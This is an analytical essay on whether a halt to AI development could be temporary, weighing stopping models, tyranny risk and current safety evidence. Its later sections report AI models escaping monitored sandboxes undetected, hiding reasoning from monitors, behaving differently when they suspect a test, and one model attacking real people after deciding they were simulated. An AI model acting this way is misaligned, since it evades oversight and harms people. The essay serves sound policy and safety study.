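People would accept a decades-long halt to AI development more readily if its supporters could honestly promise that the halt will end. Whether they can make that promise depends on how long the danger lasts. There are arguments that it will last as long as people know how to build dangerous systems, and also arguments that the risk will fall after a transition and stay low.

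### Nobody can un-invent a technology

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of good and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," he writes, so nobody could put a black ball back.

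He imagines a world in which anyone can make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could close the physics departments and confiscate window panes, but sooner or later someone would leak the secret or discover it again. Even if the bombs destroyed civilisation, the survivors would remember the method, and the danger would return once they relearned how to make glass and electricity.

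Bostrom accepts that such a vulnerability can close if people develop an affordable defence or lose the ability to make the weapon. Otherwise, the world is "permanently vulnerable".

Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. The most advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, so for now it is much easier to control than the imaginary bomb. But progress in AI algorithms weakens this barrier every year. Bostrom advises against research into easier ways of enriching uranium because they would weaken the equivalent barrier for atomic bombs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to train a given model falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that first took 10^26 operations to train would need fewer than 2 × 10^21 after ten years. A single Nvidia H100 processor could do that in about seven weeks,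 and their draft treaty would allow it without approval.

The trend may well slow before then, particularly if governments also restrict research, as they would under the draft. If it doesn't, a ban on a given level of ability would have to cover smaller and smaller computers. Governments are supposed to relax emergency measures as time passes, but they would have to tighten this one to keep it working.

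### How little a quiet year shows

The danger is also hard to observe, because a halt that works and a halt that was never necessary both produce years without a catastrophe. Suppose people initially think it equally likely that advanced AI carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year and that it carries none, and that a halt would cut the 2 percent to 1 percent. A year without a catastrophe during the halt is then 99 percent likely if the danger is real and certain if it is not, so it is very weak evidence that the danger is not real. After ten such years, people should still think there is a 47.5 percent chance that the danger is real, and after fifty years a 38 percent chance. If the halt worked perfectly, they would learn nothing from any number of years without a catastrophe.

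Quiet years are even weaker evidence that a small risk is small. The hazard rate is the chance that the feared event happens in a given year, if it has not happened already. To be 95 percent confident, from quiet years alone, that this rate was below 0.2 percent, people would need about 1,500 years without a catastrophe. A legislature cannot settle the question just by waiting, but it could learn more from smaller accidents and from a better understanding of how AI systems work.

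### Policing that never stops

Bostrom thinks a civilisation could survive a permanent vulnerability only with two capacities that no government has today. One is global governance strong enough to make rival states cooperate on vital security matters. The other is preventive policing so reliable that almost nobody could carry out a seriously illegal act.

He describes a "high-tech panopticon" to show what such policing might involve. Everyone would wear a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI software would classify what the wearer is doing and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, which is less than 1 percent of world output.

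In some scenarios, the surveillance would have to start before anyone invented the dangerous technology and last as long as the knowledge of how to make it, so it would never end. Greene's objection to permanent emergencies applies fully here, since people would be living under a new constitution rather than an exception to the old one.

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the world is vulnerable in this way, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is not. He accepts that the drawbacks of surveillance and world government matter, but leaves them almost entirely aside. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and worries about relying too heavily on governance.

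Controlling AI does not yet require a panopticon. As long as the most dangerous systems need large data centres, inspectors can monitor those buildings without watching everyone. If the computation needed falls far enough, inspecting data centres will no longer be enough. A halt that depends on counting chips is therefore better suited to being temporary than permanent, and its value depends on what people do with the time it gives them.

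### A transition after which risk stays low

Toby Ord, another philosopher, describes a more hopeful outcome in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimates about a one in ten chance that, in the next hundred years, AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. But he thinks humanity could reach "existential security", a condition in which the risk of such a catastrophe is low, though not necessarily zero, and stays low.

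Ord argues that the present period of high risk cannot last very long, because humanity will either bring the risk under control or succumb to it. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 2 percent a year, for example, humanity would have a 13 percent chance of getting through a century. A permanent emergency power that halved the risk would raise this to 37 percent, but the chance of getting through three centuries would still be only 5 percent. If the risk instead started at 2 percent a year and halved every five years, the chance of a catastrophe ever happening would be about 14 percent, even without an emergency power.

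If a danger is this large and never shrinks, permanent powers of ordinary strength only delay the catastrophe. The most important question is therefore whether anything reduces the hazard.

However, existential security does not guarantee that emergency powers could end. If the world were safe only because inspectors watched every data centre, the risk would be low but the emergency power would still be in use. The power can end only if the risk would stay low without it. Several writers have described how that might happen.

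Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose that a worldwide halt should last until AI researchers have "justified confidence" that they can resume without catastrophic risk. A more mature field would then develop the technology slowly and with international coordination. They say that what a successful end state would be still needs research, and they list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt.

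*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, proposes a plan in three phases. Governments would first prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then create stable international institutions to oversee AI, and finally support a science of intelligence good enough to build very powerful AI under human control. The prohibition could eventually be replaced, but the institutions would remain a permanent part of ordinary government.

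Another possibility is the affordable defence Bostrom mentions, such as software without exploitable flaws or rapid protection against new diseases. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this because they think some weapons, especially biological ones, are much easier to make than to defend against.

People might also ask a superintelligent AI system to keep the world safe. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines what would happen if a superintelligence held some limited authority over people. Governments are normally subject to several separate checks, such as the duty to explain decisions and the power to reverse them. These checks all require people to understand what the authority is doing, so they would weaken together under a far more capable AI system. This might end the original danger, but it would create a power that nobody could reliably check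 or take back.

These accounts describe what a safe world might look like. They are much less specific about how anyone would know that it had arrived.

### When a power stops being worth its cost

A government does not have to wait for the danger to disappear. It can give up a power once the power does too little good to justify its cost, and a simple model shows when that would be. It uses four quantities:

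- *c* is the cost of the power each year, including the benefits of AI that people go without.
- *h* is the hazard rate without the power.
- *r* is the share of that hazard which the power removes.
- *L* is the harm if the catastrophe happens, in the same units as *c*.

Each year the power prevents an expected harm of *r* × *h* × *L*, so it is worth keeping as long as

*r* × *h* × *L* > *c*

Suppose the power halves the hazard, so *r* is 0.5, and that *h* starts at 2 percent and halves every five years. The power should then end after

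5 × log₂(0.01 × *L*/*c*) years

If the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a year of the power, the power ends after about 17 years by this calculation. If it would be a million times as bad, the power ends after about 66 years. If *h* stays at 2 percent, a power that was worth starting never ends.

The case for an emergency power can end even if the danger continues indefinitely. In the 17-year example, the power reduces the total chance of catastrophe from about 14 percent to about 8 percent. Keeping it permanently after that would lower the chance by less than one more percentage point, because most of the hazard comes early.

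But the date depends heavily on the assumptions. Every tenfold increase in *L* adds about 17 years, and so does every tenfold increase in the starting hazard. If the hazard halves every ten years instead of every five, 17 years becomes 33 and 66 becomes 133. Someone who thinks mainly of economic damage might set *L* at a thousand times *c*, while someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent might set it at a million times *c* or far higher. Even if they agreed about everything else, their dates could differ by half a century.

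The rule can also end a power for a bad reason. Suppose the hazard never falls, but the power loses half its effect every five years because dangerous systems need less and less computing. The formula gives the same dates. After 17 years the government would be right to drop a ban that had stopped working, even though the danger would be as great as ever. People who saw only the repeal could easily think the danger had passed.

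### Adding the danger from the power itself

The model so far treats the power as expensive but harmless. A government able to halt AI development worldwide might also use that ability to make itself impossible to remove. Let *q* be the chance each year that the power leads to lasting tyranny, and *T* the harm if it does. The power is now worth keeping only while

*r* × *h* × *L* > *c* + *q* × *T*

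*T* could be enormous. Ord counts a world dictatorship from which humanity never recovers as an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction. If *T* equals *L*, dividing both sides by *L* gives

*r* × *h* > *c*/*L* + *q*

As *L* grows, *c*/*L* shrinks towards zero. Once it is negligible, the power should end when *r* × *h* falls to *q*, regardless of the size of the catastrophe. The table shows how many years the power should last under the earlier assumptions, with the hazard starting at 2 percent and halving every five years.

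| Yearly risk of lasting tyranny | *L* is 1,000 times *c* | *L* is a million times *c* | *L* is a billion times *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 years | 66 years | 116 years |
| 0.01 percent | 16 years | 33 years | 33 years |
| 0.1 percent | 12 years | 17 years | 17 years |
| 1 percent | Not worth starting | Not worth starting | Not worth starting |

This is a good answer to anyone who says that the threat of extinction justifies any power for any length of time. If lasting tyranny is about as bad as extinction, raising the stakes strengthens both sides of the argument equally. But this does not guarantee that the power will end. If the hazard stays at 2 percent and the yearly risk of tyranny is 0.1 percent, the power remains worth keeping every year, although after a century the chance that it has led to tyranny is nearly 10 percent.

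Supporters of a halt can reply that *q* should include only the tyranny that the halt adds, since advanced AI could itself help someone take permanent control of the world. Barnett and Scher rate the risk that the world gets stuck with harmful values or rulers as "mid" under both a halt and the present approach of light regulation, and as "high" if the United States races to dominate AI. On those ratings, a halt adds no risk of tyranny compared with the present approach, so the top row of the table applies.

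These are the judgements of two people who favour a halt, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate *q*. Surely *q* depends on how governments enforce the halt. Inspecting a few hundred data centres would help a would-be dictator much less than making everyone wear a camera. But if the computing power needed to build dangerous AI keeps falling, governments will have to rely less on inspections and more on cameras. The risk of tyranny would then rise as the ban became less effective, and both changes would bring the stopping date closer.

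### Could anyone verify an all-clear now?

To use the rule, someone has to estimate the hazard. The power ends when the hazard rate reaches 0.2 percent a year in the 17-year example and one in 500,000 in the 66-year example. The closest thing to such an estimate today is a company's report on its own models, with comments from outside reviewers.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. According to the report, the models probably do not have strong hidden abilities, and it is "very unlikely" that they are severely misaligned across all kinds of situations without the company knowing. If they misbehave only in certain situations, safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also lists ways this could be wrong, including that abilities might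 change suddenly as models grow and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes.

METR, an outside evaluation group, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

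An all-clear of this kind holds only until the models improve, and they are improving quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that on well-specified tasks Anthropic's models were progressing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR agreed in a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

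The public has little chance of checking these findings. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, and perhaps a safety concern too, but a legislature deciding whether to lift a halt might have to rely on evidence it could not publish, as Congress did with the bulk collection of phone records. Even with full access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

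Reviewers also rely partly on periods without incidents. When METR (2026) assessed an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, but would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is fair evidence that a model does not misbehave often, but it does very little to rule out one that would misbehave once, in a rare situation where it could do great damage.

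#### Models that recognise a test

Testing and monitoring would have to supply the rest of the evidence, and both are becoming less dependable. Companies commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says this kind of oversight is essential because "alignment is not solved". The technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

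A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The institute also asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a model can do) while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of attempts, against less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to take part. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated steps.

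In one test before its release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs. This matters if the suspicion changes what the model does. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic has barely tried to find out how. Using tools that read a model's internal states, the company found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 percent for the earlier Opus 5. But cheema points out that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

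Suspecting that a situation is simulated can make a model behave worse. In July 2026 an earlier model, Mythos 5, attacked real people outside the exercise during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models.

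Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thought the situation was simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight, because a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone. Tests of present models are therefore much better at detecting danger than at showing that there is none.

In December 2026, nobody could certify that the danger from advanced AI had ended, or even that the hazard was below 0.2 percent a year. Outside reviewers can offer, at best, an informed guess about particular models at a particular time. The institute still finds monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or that requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves, which leaves open whether research could reverse them.

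### Three meanings of "structurally impossible"

The claim that temporary emergency authority over AI is structurally impossible could mean that nobody can set a date for its end, that no event can mark its end, or that no legislature will let it lapse. These claims affect different steps of the numbered argument about emergencies that cannot end.

#### Nobody can set a date

Read literally, this is false. Step 2 of the argument requires a recognisable point at which the power ends, and Finke's five-year limit provides one by setting a clear date.

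A defender of the argument can reply that such an expiry date is a pretence, because nothing about AI will change that day. If the danger is still as great as supporters of the power believe, letting the power lapse would be reckless, and if they intend to renew it anyway, the date was never really an end. The stopping model gives this reply some support, since reasonable assumptions produce dates from 12 years to more than a century away, and nobody knows enough now to choose the right one.

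But a date can be useful even if it is wrong. A five-year limit forces a decision at a time when people will know more about how fast the hazard is falling and whether the power still works. The power would end if nobody could make a convincing case for keeping it. This answers the claim about dates, but leaves the same problem to the people who vote on renewal.

#### No event can mark the end

This is step 3 of the argument applied to AI, and it is the most persuasive of the three. The knowledge will persist, quiet years are weak evidence that the danger has ended, and models increasingly recognise the tests meant to show whether they are safe. The claim is true today for the danger as a whole.

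The danger from AI would be structurally endless only if the problem were permanent, and it may not be. Regulators already certify that some risks are very small without waiting for a long record of safety. They require a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, and engineers show this by testing the parts and calculating how they could fail together. If researchers understood AI systems that well, they could do something similar. The danger would then end in stages, as each kind of system was certified, rather than all at once.

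The best answer to this is that a capable AI system may behave differently when it is being tested, whereas aircraft certification works because the parts obey the same physics in the laboratory and in the air. Engineers also cannot list every way in which a system more intelligent than they are might fail. These are serious obstacles, and nobody has shown either how to overcome them or that they are insurmountable. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that the danger cannot yet be said to end, but not that it never can be.

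Even if the danger from AI never ends, an emergency power to deal with it can, because the power can be tied to a narrower event, such as the repair of a known flaw. People who consider the danger permanent can fairly object that the public would be no safer on the day the power ended. That is a reason to think it unwise to end the power then, but doing so would still be possible.

#### No legislature will let go

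The argument depends on this claim to get from step 3 to its conclusion. The claim is false as a general rule, because Truman's emergency and several counter-terrorism powers ended while the dangers that prompted them continued.

Someone who believes the claim can reply that AI is different. Governments could mostly manage without the emergency powers they gave up, and nobody thought that letting those powers lapse could lead to human extinction. A legislator who voted to lift a halt on AI would be taking a risk on behalf of everyone alive. The larger people think *L* is, the longer they will want to wait before lifting the halt. If the hazard does not fall, those who care only about preventing the catastrophe will never have a reason to lift it.

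But a halt would also do far more harm than most of the powers that have lasted for decades. Besides hurting the AI companies, it would deprive everyone else of whatever medicines and other benefits the technology would have brought. That makes it more like the Covid-19 lockdowns, which some governments lifted before it was safe, than like a sanctions programme. No past measure has been both this harmful and this widely thought necessary for human survival, so nobody can be sure whether a legislature would keep the halt in place. The lockdowns suggest that it might well lift the halt too early.
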